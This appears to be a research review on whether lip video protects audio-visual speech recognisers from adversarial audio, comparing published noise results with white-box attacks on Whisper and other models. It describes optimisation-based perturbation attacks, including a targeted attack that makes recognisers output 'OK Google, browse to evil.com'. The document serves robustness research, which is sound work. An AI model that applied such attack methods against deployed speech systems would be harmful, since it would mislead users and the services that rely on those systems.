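# Does lip reading protect speech recognition from adversarial audio as it does from noise?

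## Speech recognition from sound and lip movements

Audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR) is the automatic transcription of speech from the sound of a voice and video of the speaker's lips. People also combine sound and sight. In the McGurk effect, someone who hears one syllable while watching a mouth form another perceives a third. *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Kim, 2025) lists this effect among the inspirations for the field. *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Shi, Hsu and Mohamed, 2022) dates the first studies to more than sixty years ago. The main advantage of AVSR is that it copes better with noise. A crowded room degrades the sound but not the video of the lips, so a recogniser that uses both makes far fewer mistakes there than one that uses sound alone.

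An attacker can also corrupt the sound by adding a faint signal, computed to make a recogniser mishear the words, that leaves them clear to human listeners. It is much less obvious whether lip video helps against this.

### From waveform and mouth to text

Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "pack the big boxes before noon" in front of a camera. *Noise-Robust AV-ASR Using Visual Features Both in the Whisper Encoder and Decoder* (Li, Graave and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical way to process the recording. The microphone takes 16,000 samples a second, so the waveform is a list of 32,000 numbers. Software cuts it into about 200 overlapping frames, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the one before, and measures the energy of each frame in 26 frequency bands. The camera takes 25 pictures a second, which makes 50 pictures. In each one, the software locates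 the mouth, keeps a greyscale square of 96 by 96 pixels around it, and then trims the square to 88 by 88.

The model processes the sound and the lip movements with separate encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns raw input into a series of vectors, each a list of numbers that summarises one moment. Li and colleagues use the encoder of Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of speech, for the sound. They use AV-HuBERT, a network that learned from unlabelled video of people talking, for the lips. The model then combines the encoders' outputs, a step called fusion, and a decoder produces the transcript a fragment at a time. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every fragment in its vocabulary, given the combined output and the text so far, and a search over likely sequences determines the final wording.

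Systems differ most in how they fuse audio and video. Early fusion merges the two streams in the encoder, either by concatenating each video vector with the matching audio vector or by adding the two, and every later stage works on the combined result. Video has fewer frames than audio, so the system repeats video frames to match.

Middle fusion keeps the encoders separate and lets the decoder use both through cross-attention. For each fragment of text, the decoder weights every vector from an encoder by relevance and sums the results. *Whisper-Flamingo* (2024) added lip features to Whisper in this way. The new layers have gates that start at zero, so the model begins training as ordinary Whisper and gradually learns to use the video.

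Early fusion becomes hard to train as models grow. Li and colleagues' early-fusion version of the "small" Whisper model had an error rate of 36% on clean sound, compared with 1.3% for the audio-only model. To address this, they used the lip features in both the encoder and the decoder.

Newer systems use a large language model as the decoder. *Large Language Models are Strong Audio-Visual Speech Recognition Learners* (Cappellazzo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, Llama-AVSR, built from ready-made encoders and Meta's Llama 3.1. Small trainable layers compress the audio and video vectors and convert them into tokens, the units a language model takes as input. At the compression rates in the paper, the two-second clip becomes 25 audio tokens and 25 video tokens. The system joins these with a written instruction to transcribe, and the language model continues the sequence with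 the transcript. In *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) object that earlier systems of this type convert sound and video independently or fuse them only shallowly, so the two streams do little to complement each other. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) compares the two families of systems, using three encoder-decoder models with cross-attention and three language models with joined tokens.

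An attack on the sound can affect the lip features only once the model combines the two streams. If the encoders are separate, the lip vectors stay unchanged until the decoder or language model combines them with the audio. Under early fusion, the altered sound mixes with the lip features inside the encoder. In every design, changes hidden in the sound can reach the transcript.

### Counting errors and measuring noise

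The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For example, if a speaker says "pack the big boxes before noon" and the system returns "back the boxes before noon now", it has substituted "back" for "pack", deleted "big" and inserted "now". Three errors in a six-word sentence give a WER of 50%.

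WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. If the speaker says "turn left" and the system outputs "learn how to lift it", it has made two substitutions and three insertions against two spoken words, a WER of 250%. In the *Whisper-Flamingo* tests, an audio-only Whisper reached 144% in very loud background chatter. Some papers cap WER at 100%, including *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), so their figures are hard to compare with uncapped ones when a model is failing badly.

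The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) gives the power of the speech relative to the added sound, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of speech / power of added sound)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the speech and the added sound are equally powerful. The speech has ten times the power of the added sound at 10 dB, a hundred times at 20 dB and ten thousand times at 40 dB. Below 0 dB, the added sound is more powerful. A high SNR therefore means that the added sound is quiet relative to the speech. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* gives 20 to 25 dB as a rule of thumb for the level above which people would typically struggle to hear the added sound.

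Babble, the sound of many people talking at once, is the most important kind of noise in this literature. Li and colleagues create it by mixing utterances from 30 speakers. Babble makes speech harder to recognise because it is also made up of voices.

Lip movements carry less information about speech than sound does, even in a perfect recording. Many speech sounds look the same, and a group of sounds that look alike is called a viseme. For example, p, b and m all begin with closed lips, so silent video cannot distinguish "pack" from "back". Cappellazzo and colleagues report that on LRS3, a standard collection of TED talks, Llama-AVSR had a WER of 24.0% from lips alone, 0.79% from sound alone and 0.77% from both. Video adds almost nothing to clean sound, but in noise it can rule out candidates. An m and an n are easy to confuse by ear, for example, but the lips close only for the m.

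### Perturbations found by optimisation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually small, found by optimisation to make a model err. Specifying one requires an objective and a size limit. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, defined both for an attack on DeepSpeech, an audio-only recogniser. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the waveform x and seeks the quietest δ for which the recogniser transcribes x + δ as a chosen phrase t. The perturbation has one adjustment for each sample, so 32,000 in a two-second clip.

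That condition is either met or unmet, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a loss, a number that falls as t becomes more probable, and solve

minimise |δ|² + c · loss(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

Here c sets how much success counts against quietness. Each time a solution turns up they lower τ and search again, until they find no more. The method reached every phrase they tried, with perturbations averaging −31 dB relative to the speech. (That figure is not an SNR. It compares the peaks of the two waveforms and ignores their average power, and its sign runs the other way.)

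This is a targeted attack, since the attacker chooses the transcript. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong transcript. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for audio-only recognisers, includes one. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to raise the loss on the correct transcript, and after each step brings it back within a limit on its SNR. Attacks tailored to each recording raised the WER of the main English models in the benchmark by between 31 and 89 percentage points. Carlini and Wagner found untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because turning "sentence" into "sentense" does an adversary little good. That seems right about a misspelling, but these increases in WER suggest it is not true of untargeted attacks in general.

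Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Such an attacker can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to each sample of the waveform. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and usually sends inputs and observes outputs. This attacker has to estimate by trial how to change the waveform, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to find out how bad the worst case is.

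The same method works on a model with two inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) attacked a model that concatenates features from a sound encoder and a video encoder. They altered both streams, with one limit on the size of changes to audio samples and another for pixels. In this section, an audio-only attack is one where the pixel limit is zero, so the attacker changes the sound an audio-visual model receives but not the video.

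### The argument from noise to attack

It is natural to expect lips to help against such an attack. The reasoning goes:

1. Lip video cuts errors when the sound is corrupted.
2. An adversarial perturbation corrupts the sound.
3. The attack leaves the video untouched.
4. So lip video should cut errors under attack.

Premise 1 has good experimental support for noise. Premise 3 holds by definition for an audio-only attack, but it is weaker than it seems, because an attacker can leave the video unchanged and still take it into account by optimising the audio against the whole model, with the video as a fixed input.

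"Corrupted" in premise 2 could mean two things. Loud babble covers up parts of the speech, so human listeners lose words along with the machine. An adversarial perturbation doesn't have to cover up any speech. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid perturbations beneath louder parts of the recording. These produced the attacker's full sentence every time, yet a human study found them effectively imperceptible, and the original words could still be heard. If "corrupted" means that information about the words is missing, premise 2 looks false for attacks like these. If it means only that the sound has changed in a way that causes errors, premise 2 is true, but then the noise experiments cover only part of what premise 1 asserts.

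Lip reading could still protect speech recognition from adversarial audio. An attacker who can change only the audio cannot alter the lip video, so a model that gives the video enough weight might reject a false transcript that doesn't match the lip movements. This argument is separate from the one based on noise, and it depends on how the model uses the video.

There is also some direct reason to doubt that robustness to noise carries over to attacks. In the benchmark by Shah and colleagues, environmental noise did far less damage to the large Whisper model than to the large Wav2Vec 2.0, another audio-only recogniser (3.1 against 19.0 on their difficulty-adjusted scale). But attacks tailored to each recording did more damage to Whisper, raising its WER by 53.6 points, compared with 31.1 for Wav2Vec. NIST warns that redundant information across a model's inputs does not necessarily protect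 it against a perturbation of one input. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks? (2021)* was an early study of a version of this question, for models that recognise events in video and for attacks on both the audio and the visual stream.

To settle the matter for speech, one would compare two quantities. The noise gain is the reduction in WER from adding lip video when the sound contains ordinary noise:

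noise gain = WER(audio-only, noise) − WER(audio-visual, noise)

The adversarial gain is the same reduction when the sound carries a perturbation optimised against the model under test, at equal SNR:

adversarial gain = WER(audio-only, its own perturbation) − WER(audio-visual, its own perturbation)

Each model should be tested with a perturbation made for it. Playing the audio-only model's perturbation to the audio-visual model would test whether attacks transfer between models, and transferred attacks are easier to resist. The models should also match in everything except the video. Shi and colleagues came close to this in their noise tests by fine-tuning the same pretrained network for both models, with zeros in place of the lip features for the audio-only one. In babble at 0 dB, the audio-only model had a word error rate (WER) of 15.7% and the audio-visual model 5.8%, a noise gain of 9.9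 points.

Noise and attacks are hard to compare at equal SNR because the tested ranges meet only at 10 dB. Shi and colleagues tested noise between −10 and 10 dB, while the attacks in *Speech Robust Bench* lie between 10 and 40 dB. At 10 dB, the noise gain from adding video was only 0.6 points in babble (2.6% against 2.0%), because babble that quiet causes few errors. An attack at the same SNR can cause the audio-only model to make far more errors, which leaves more for video to correct. The adversarial gain could then exceed the noise gain even if the transcript remained useless, so the remaining WER matters as much as the gain. An attack can also degrade both models so badly that the gain shrinks to nothing.

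Many published studies measure how much lip reading improves speech recognition in noise. There appears to be no published study that measures its benefit against adversarial audio by attacking only the sound and comparing an audio-visual model with a matched audio-only model.

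## How much lip reading helps in acoustic noise

The evidence that seeing a speaker helps in noise begins with human listeners. Sumby and Pollack (1954), in *Visual Contribution to Speech Intelligibility in Noise*, tested how many words people caught with and without a view of the speaker's face, at several noise levels and with vocabularies of 8 to 256 words. The face added most in loud noise. They also expressed the benefit as a share of the largest benefit possible:

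relative benefit = (score with face − score without) / (100% − score without)

Seeing the speaker's face recovered roughly the same share of the words missed by ear at every noise level. If that share is one half, a listener who catches 20% of the words by ear gets 60% by also seeing the face, and a listener who catches 90% by ear gets 95%. The second listener gains less only because they missed fewer words to begin with.

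Later research suggests that the benefit also shrinks when the noise is extreme. Battista, Collesei and colleagues (2025), in *Lip-Reading*, describe an experiment in which seeing the speaker helped most at an SNR of −12 dB, improving word recognition by about 45%. The benefit was smaller at −24 dB, where listeners could hardly make out any speech to combine with what they saw.

### The AV-HuBERT experiment

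For machines, the matched audio-only and audio-visual models that Shi and colleagues tested in 2022 are a good reference point. Both start from AV-HuBERT, a network pretrained on 1,759 hours of video without transcripts. Pretraining hid stretches of each clip and trained the network to predict which cluster of similar speech frames each hidden frame belonged to. Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 433 hours of transcribed TED talks from LRS3. At both stages, they added babble, music, natural sounds or a single competing speaker to some of the audio. The tests used separate noise recordings at five levels.

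Word error rates (%) on the LRS3 test set, with the noise gain in percentage points:

| SNR | Babble: sound only | Babble: with lips | Noise gain | One other speaker: sound only | One other speaker: with lips | Noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 97.5 | 34.9 | 62.6 | 81.7 | 11.4 | 70.3 |
| −5 dB | 62.3 | 16.6 | 45.7 | 56.2 | 4.6 | 51.6 |
| 0 dB | 15.7 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 37.3 | 2.9 | 34.4 |
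| 5 dB | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 19.0 | 2.2 | 16.8 |
| 10 dB | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| No added noise | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

In babble at −10 dB, the audio-only model gets almost every word wrong. Adding lip video cuts the errors by nearly two thirds. Without added noise, lip video prevents about one error per 500 words.

Dividing each gain by the audio-only error rate gives a rough machine equivalent of Sumby and Pollack's share. With one competing speaker, lip reading removes 78% to 92% of the errors at every noise level, so the share is fairly stable, as it was for people. In babble, the share is 63% to 73% from −10 to 0 dB, but drops to 23% at 10 dB and about 12% without noise. The errors that remain in nearly clean sound are probably ones that lip reading can't fix, such as mistakes on unfamiliar names.

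### The gain in decibels

The gain from lip reading in percentage points depends heavily on how many errors the audio-only model makes. Another measure of the benefit is how much more noise a recogniser can tolerate when it also has video of the lips. Lin and Harte (2024), in *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, call this the effective SNR gain. They take the WER of the audio-only model at 0 dB, find the lower SNR at which the audio-visual model has the same WER, and report the difference between the two SNRs.

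In the results from Shi and colleagues, at signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 5 dB, lip reading helps about as much as lowering the babble by 5 dB, which cuts its power to about a third. With lips, the WER at −5 dB is 16.6%, close to the 15.7% from sound alone at 0 dB. The model with lips at 5 dB and the model without them at 10 dB both score 2.6%. Lip reading reduces WER by 45.7 points at −5 dB but by only 2.5 points at 5 dB, even though the gain in decibels barely changes, because reducing noise that is already quiet prevents few errors.

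The gain is much larger when the noise is one competing speaker. The model that reads lips has a WER of 11.4% at −10 dB, the lowest SNR in the test. The audio-only model has a WER of 19.0% at 5 dB and 8.3% at 10 dB, so it would reach 11.4% at roughly 8 dB. The gain is therefore about 18 dB, equivalent to cutting the power of the other voice by a factor of around sixty. The 8 dB figure is interpolated between points 5 dB apart, so the gain could easily be off by a decibel.

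Lin and Harte applied the measure to three other recognisers in pink noise, a steady noise with most of its power at low frequencies. The gains ranged from 2.3 to 4.4 dB on LRS3 and from 3.7 to 6.1 dB on LRS2, a similar collection of BBC television clips. *Audio-Visual Efficient Conformer for Robust Speech Recognition* (Burchi and Timofte, 2023) describes one of the three, AVEC, which was designed partly to stop audio-visual models from ignoring the video. AVEC had the largest gains on both collections but also made the most errors in noise. Auto-AVSR, trained on about four times as much data, made the fewest errors and gained only 2.5 dB on LRS3 and 3.7 dB on LRS2. A low error rate in noise can therefore come mostly from recognising the audio well.

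Lin and Harte also checked that seeing the lips improved the systems' accuracy. They digitally covered the mouth for the first third of each word in LRS2 and tested the systems in pink noise at 0 dB. Auto-AVSR's WER rose from 3.5% to 6.1%, and AVEC's from 15.6% to 24.6%.

Human gains are of a similar size, though they vary a lot with the test. Nielsen (2004), in *Segmental differences in the visual contribution to speech intelligibility*, points out that the benefit of seeing the speaker's face in Sumby and Pollack's data depended on vocabulary size, and that they never claimed the 15 dB benefit often attributed to them. Nielsen also summarises two later experiments with sentences, which found average benefits of 11 dB and 6.4 dB. In the first, the benefit for individual sentences ranged from 3 to 22 dB. *Audio-visual speech-in-noise tests for evaluating speech reception thresholds*, a review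 of clinical tests, gives a range of 1.5 to 5 dB.

All these conversions rely on the assumption that damage increases regularly with noise level. That is reasonable for babble, but an optimised perturbation can do great damage even when it is quiet, so there is no reason to expect the 5 dB figure to apply to adversarial audio.

### Filling in sounds and picking out a voice

The difference between 5 dB and 18 dB suggests that lip reading helps in more than one way, including by supplying speech sounds that the noise has hidden. Nielsen reviews experiments on which consonants people confuse, and the errors people make by ear complement those they make by eye. In noise, listeners can usually still tell whether a consonant is voiced (b rather than p) or nasal (m rather than b). They have most trouble telling where in the mouth the speaker makes it, which separates p from t and k, but this is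 also the easiest feature to see on the speaker's face. In one of the experiments, people who watched silent video sorted consonants into five places of articulation with 98% accuracy.

Seeing the speaker's face can also mislead listeners. In Nielsen's own experiment, 16 listeners identified words that differed in one consonant, heard in noise. Seeing the speaker helped with most consonants, especially those made with the teeth against the lip or tongue, such as f and th. But it made r harder to recognise, because most listeners who saw an r reported a w.

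Evidence that machines fill in sounds in the same way is weaker. Lin and Harte compared each system's errors with human ratings of how easy words are to lip-read. In noise at 0 and −5 dB, AVEC made slightly fewer errors on words rated easier to lip-read (a correlation of −0.15). Auto-AVSR's errors had no significant relationship with the ratings when it had both sound and video.

Lip movements also indicate which voice to transcribe. When two people talk at once, an audio-only model may pick up both voices clearly but have no way to tell which one is the target. This would explain a result from Shi and colleagues. At 0 dB, their audio-only model had an error rate of 37.3% with one competing speaker and 15.7% with babble, although the thirty mixed voices in babble should mask more of the speech. When the model also had the lips, its error rate with a competing speaker fell to 2.9%, half the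 5.8% with babble. Most of the words must have been recoverable from the mixture, and the model needed a way to tell which ones belonged to the speaker on screen.

Babble has no single competing voice for lip reading to help reject, so more of the benefit has to come from filling in masked sounds, which lip movements do less completely. Consistent with this, *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that babble was harder than a competing speaker, music or natural noise on LRS3, particularly below 0 dB.

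### Learning to use the lips

A recogniser needs more than a video input to get these benefits. Shi and colleagues point out that a model trained on clean sound can easily predict the words from the sound, and so may never learn to use the lips. They tested this by adding noise during pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither, using a smaller version of AV-HuBERT fine-tuned on 30 hours of transcribed speech. The table gives the WER (%) averaged over four types of noise and five noise levels.

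| Noise in pretraining | Noise in fine-tuning | Sound only | With lips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.3 | 28.2 |
| Yes | No | 33.8 | 12.5 |
| No | Yes | 37.3 | 13.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 33.3 | 10.3 |

Adding noise at either stage of training cut the audio-visual model's errors by more than half, but the audio-only model's by only a fifth to a quarter. With noise at both stages, lip reading removed 69% of the audio-only model's errors, compared with 39% when all the training was clean. On clean test sound, the two audio-visual models had almost identical error rates (4.0% without noise in training and 4.1% with it), so testing only on clean sound would not have shown the difference.

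*Candor-LR* (Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with the larger AV-HuBERT. On LRS3 in babble at −10 dB, adding noise to a quarter of the training clips reduced the WER with lip reading from 78.6% to 30.8%. But noise training could make recognition worse on unfamiliar speech. For a model trained only on TED talks, it raised the WER on recorded video calls in babble at 10 dB from 39.0% to 69.5%, possibly because the model adapted too closely to one combination of speech and noise. These results don't show whether noise training helps against an optimised perturbation.

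### Newer tests

Most of these results come from LRS3, in which practised speakers give prepared talks into good microphones. Jain and colleagues built Candor-LR from 1,656 ordinary two-person video calls. They trained AV-HuBERT with added noise on these calls, LRS2 and LRS3, and tested it on callers who were not in the training data.

| SNR, babble | Sound only (WER, %) | With lips (WER, %) | Noise gain (points) |
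|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 123.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| −5 dB | 114.7 | 57.9 | 56.9 |
| 0 dB | 77.5 | 27.6 | 49.9 |
| 5 dB | 46.2 | 16.7 | 29.5 |
| 10 dB | 31.0 | 12.4 | 18.6 |
| No added noise | 13.9 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

The gain at 0 dB is five times the 9.9 points that Shi and colleagues measured at that level on TED talks. With lip reading, the model did better in babble at 10 dB than the audio-only model did without babble. The gain was largest at −5 dB and smaller at −10 dB, so the face helped the model most at an intermediate level of noise, as it did the listeners Battista and colleagues describe. The reference transcripts for Candor-LR came from a commercial speech recogniser, so some of the errors counted may be mistakes in the transcripts.

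*Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the next fragment of text with and without lip video, on LRS3 with noise from 0 to −15 dB. At −15 dB the fragments fall into two groups, one where the two predictions are nearly the same and one where they have almost nothing in common. As the disagreement grows, errors from audio alone rise steeply, while errors with lip video stay fairly steady. Lip reading therefore seems to help mostly where the audio-only prediction has failed.

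Error rates from different papers are hard to compare, even at the same SNR. *M2S-AVSR* (2026) warns that researchers generate babble in different ways. For AVEC on the LRS2 test set at 0 dB, Lin and Harte measured a WER of 15.6% in pink noise, while Xue, Liu and colleagues list 5.0% in *AD-AVSR* (2025). The type of noise, and possibly the decoding settings, must account for this threefold difference. On LRS3, Xue and colleagues report 4.7% at 0 dB and 8.2% at −5 dB for their own system, compared with the 5.8% and 16.6% that Shi and colleagues report in babble. This looks like an advance, but it's hard to tell how large without a common noise recording. Comparisons between models with and without lip input are safer within a single paper.

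### When the lips alone do better

If a recogniser could detect that the sound was useless, it could ignore the sound and do at least as well as lip reading alone. Current models often fail to do this in very loud noise.

Buitrago, Gálvez and Hernando (2026), in *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation*, wanted to train recognisers for languages with little transcribed video. They paired each recording in 512 hours of Spanish speech with a photograph of a face and used software to animate the lips to match. They then fine-tuned AV-HuBERT on this material and 206 hours of real video, and made audio-only and video-only versions in the same way. In babble from 0 to −20 dB, adding lip video reduced WER by only about 5% to 10% in relative terms. The video-only model was slightly better than the audiovisual one below −3 dB in babble, but only from about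 −18 dB down in technical and environmental noise.

The small gain is partly due to weak lip reading. The video-only model had a WER of 67% to 98% on the three Spanish test sets. Buitrago and colleagues also started from a version of AV-HuBERT pretrained on clean audio, which may have left the model too dependent on audio.

The same thing happens with better lip readers, though. On Candor-LR at −10 dB, the combined model's 82.0% was worse than the 69.5% from video alone. The TED talks in LRS3 show signs of it too. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) reports a WER of 28.7% for AV-HuBERT from lips alone, while the combined model of Shi and colleagues had 34.9% in babble at −10 dB. The two models were fine-tuned separately, so this comparison is looser than the others.

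Bad audio can therefore make a model less accurate than it would be from lip reading alone, even when the video is good. The size of this drop depends on how the model weights audio and video.

### What remains in clean sound

In sound without added noise, lip video usually helps very little. Jain and Harte tested the released versions of three recognisers on six collections of speech. On LRS3, adding the lips changed WER from 1.00% to 0.90% for Auto-AVSR, from 1.95% to 1.47% for AV-HuBERT and from 0.74% to 0.79% for Llama-AVSR. Cappellazzo and colleagues had found a gain of 0.02 points for Llama-AVSR, so even the direction of such a small effect is uncertain. The benefit grew with noise in *Beyond the Mouth* (2026), where features of the mouth and lower face raised sentence recognition accuracy by 0.5 percentage points in clean sound, 1.2 at 10 dB, 2.6 at 5 dB and 7.9 at 0 dB.

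On speech unlike their training data, the systems often did worse with video. On GRID, a collection of six-word commands, video raised Auto-AVSR's WER from 12.6% to 21.5% and doubled Llama-AVSR's from 42% to 84%. On TCD-TIMIT, a collection of clearly recorded read sentences, all three systems did worse with video, even when the speakers were professionals trained to be easy to lip-read. The main exception was a set of recordings in which the speakers heard loud noise through headphones and exaggerated their mouth movements in response. On those recordings, video reduced Auto-AVSR's WER from 14.0% to 11.7%.

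Candor-LR is a more important exception, because lip reading still cut the error rate by 5.4 points there without any added noise. Video calls are not clean recordings to begin with, and the audio-only model got about one word in seven wrong. The released recognisers, which had not trained on calls, gained between 0 and 1.6 points from lip reading on the same test set. Buitrago and colleagues also found a sizeable gain without added noise for Catalan, where the audio-only error rate was again high. Lip reading cut it from 23.1% to 19.6% with a model trained entirely on synthetic video.

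So the gain nearly vanishes in clean sound mainly because a good audio-only model leaves few errors there for the lips to correct.

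## How an adversarial perturbation differs from noise

An adversarial perturbation can cause many errors in nearly clean sound, while equally faint noise causes few. This casts doubt on premise 2, which assumes that a perturbation corrupts sound in the same sense as noise does. Results from noise apply to attacks only if that assumption holds.

### What stays in the signal

Ordinary noise arises independently of the recogniser, so to cause many errors it generally has to be loud enough to mask speech sounds or add competing ones. An adversarial perturbation at an SNR of 40 dB has about 1% of the amplitude of the speech, so it can mask only very faint sounds.

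Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, compared noise and perturbations by adding each, at an SNR of 20 dB, to a three-second stretch of each recording in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They transcribed the results with the large Wav2Vec 2.0 model. White noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, changed the WER of about 2% by no more than 0.2 points. A standard gradient attack raised it to between 12% and 17%. Their own attack, which uses a language model to guess the speaker's next words and generates the perturbation in real time, raised it to between 11% and 36%. Masking can't explain these errors, since white noise of the same power barely changed the WER.

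A machine could also still recover the words. Perturbations of this kind, built without access to Whisper, left the small Whisper model's word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its 4% on clean speech.

A faint perturbation therefore masks few sounds for lip reading to fill in and adds no second voice for it to reject. Lip reading can help only by moving the model's decision back towards words that are still in the audio.

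*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses an SNR of 30 dB as its main attack level but warns that an SNR for the whole recording does not guarantee that listeners can't hear the change. A perturbation hidden under a loud vowel may be obvious in the pause that follows.

### Why direction matters more than loudness

A recogniser chooses between possible transcripts by comparing their scores. In the simplest case, the lead of the correct word over a wrong one is a weighted sum of the d samples in the waveform:

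score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The model gets the word right as long as the score is positive. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by

w · δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖δ‖ are the lengths of w and δ, each the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and θ is the angle between them. The perturbation's energy fixes ‖δ‖, so at a given SNR only the angle can vary.

An attacker who knows w chooses δ to point in the opposite direction. The cosine between the two is then −1, and the score falls by ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, the largest drop possible for a perturbation of this energy.

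White noise points in a random direction in d dimensions. Its squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and each has the same average, so that average is 1/d. One of the axes can be chosen to lie along w, so the cosine between the noise and w is typically about 1/√d in size, and the noise typically moves the score by about ‖w‖ ‖δ‖/√d. At equal energy, the attack moves the score about √d times as far.

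Random noise affects the score less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size because random changes mostly cancel. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and every sample changes by the same small amount η. An attacker can match the sign of each change to its weight, so the 16,000 changes in one second of sound raise the score by 16,000η. With random signs, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so the net change is typically about 126η.

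For one second of audio at 16,000 samples a second, √d is about 126. White noise would need about 126 times the amplitude of the perturbation to move the score as far, a difference of 20 · log₁₀(126), or 42 dB. In this model, an attack at an SNR of 42 dB shifts the score as much as white noise at 0 dB.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier with d-dimensional inputs, the distance to a label change in a random direction is, with high probability, around √d times the distance to the nearest point where the label changes. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for other kinds of random noise.

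Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only a random subspace with m dimensions, and found that the smallest successful perturbation is then √(d/m) times the size of the unrestricted one. If m is 1% of d, it is ten times the size. This reduces the attacker's advantage over random noise by 20 dB, which leaves 22 dB for one second of sound. An attacker whose options are limited, perhaps because the perturbation has to be hard to hear, could therefore keep much of the advantage. However, the theorem covers only subspaces chosen at random, and the limits of human hearing are not random.

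### Limits of the calculation

Speech recognisers are not linear, so as a perturbation grows, the most damaging direction changes and the score may stop falling at the original rate. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the input. They then tested it on four image networks, using subspaces with as few as 1% of the input dimensions. The perturbations they found were on average within 10% of the predicted size. This is good evidence that the geometry can hold in deep networks, but they did not test speech recognisers.

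A transcript also depends on many scores, each based mostly on a short part of the recording. The calculation ignores this, so the predicted advantage grows with the length of the clip. The LibriSpeech test recordings last 7.4 seconds on average, which would give an advantage of 51 dB. Much of that increase is probably an artifact of the calculation, because changing the sound several seconds away from a word is an inefficient way to change how that word is transcribed.

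Unlike white noise, babble has most of its energy at the same frequencies as speech and changes over time as speech does. Its randomness is therefore spread over fewer directions, and the recogniser is likely to be sensitive to many of them. If babble varied freely in only 1,000 directions, and w lay among them, the gap would shrink from 42 to 30 dB. The 1,000 is illustrative, but the gap should be smaller for babble than for white noise.

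### Whisper in noise and under attack

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether Whisper's robustness to noise extends to white-box attacks. They attacked all nine versions of Whisper then available, and a Transformer recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained only on LibriSpeech.

Olivier and Raj ran the untargeted attack on 75 recordings. It took 200 gradient steps to raise the loss on the correct transcript, with the SNR fixed at 35 or 40 dB. Each recording took about two minutes for the medium model on one A100 graphics processor. The targeted attack was designed to make the model output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". It took up to 2,000 steps and about 25 minutes per recording, so they used only 17 recordings. The first fragment of the target was unusually hard to change, so they gave it extra weight in the loss.

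| Model | Clean WER (%) | White noise, 0 dB (%) | Untargeted attack, 40 dB (%) | Untargeted attack, 35 dB (%) | Targeted success (%) | Average SNR of targeted attacks (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 | 100 | 37.0 |
| Whisper small, English only | 1.9 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 82.4 | 40.0 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 | 52.9 | 32.0 |
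| Whisper medium | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 | 64.7 | 29.5 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 | 82.4 | 26.6 |

The SpeechBrain model and the small multilingual Whisper are the most useful pair to compare because they are similar in size and accuracy. Whisper's WER was 37 points lower than the SpeechBrain model's in white noise, but only 1.7 points lower under the attack at 40 dB. Training on a huge and varied collection of speech had made Whisper much better in noise but hardly any better under an untargeted attack.

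Targeted attacks were somewhat harder against the multilingual models. The 35 to 45 dB range that the paper highlights fits the English-only models, but the three largest multilingual models needed louder perturbations, averaging 27 to 32 dB. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's rule that a targeted attack counts only above 30 dB. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because success rates of 52.9% and 82.4% represent nine and fourteen successes on only 17 recordings.

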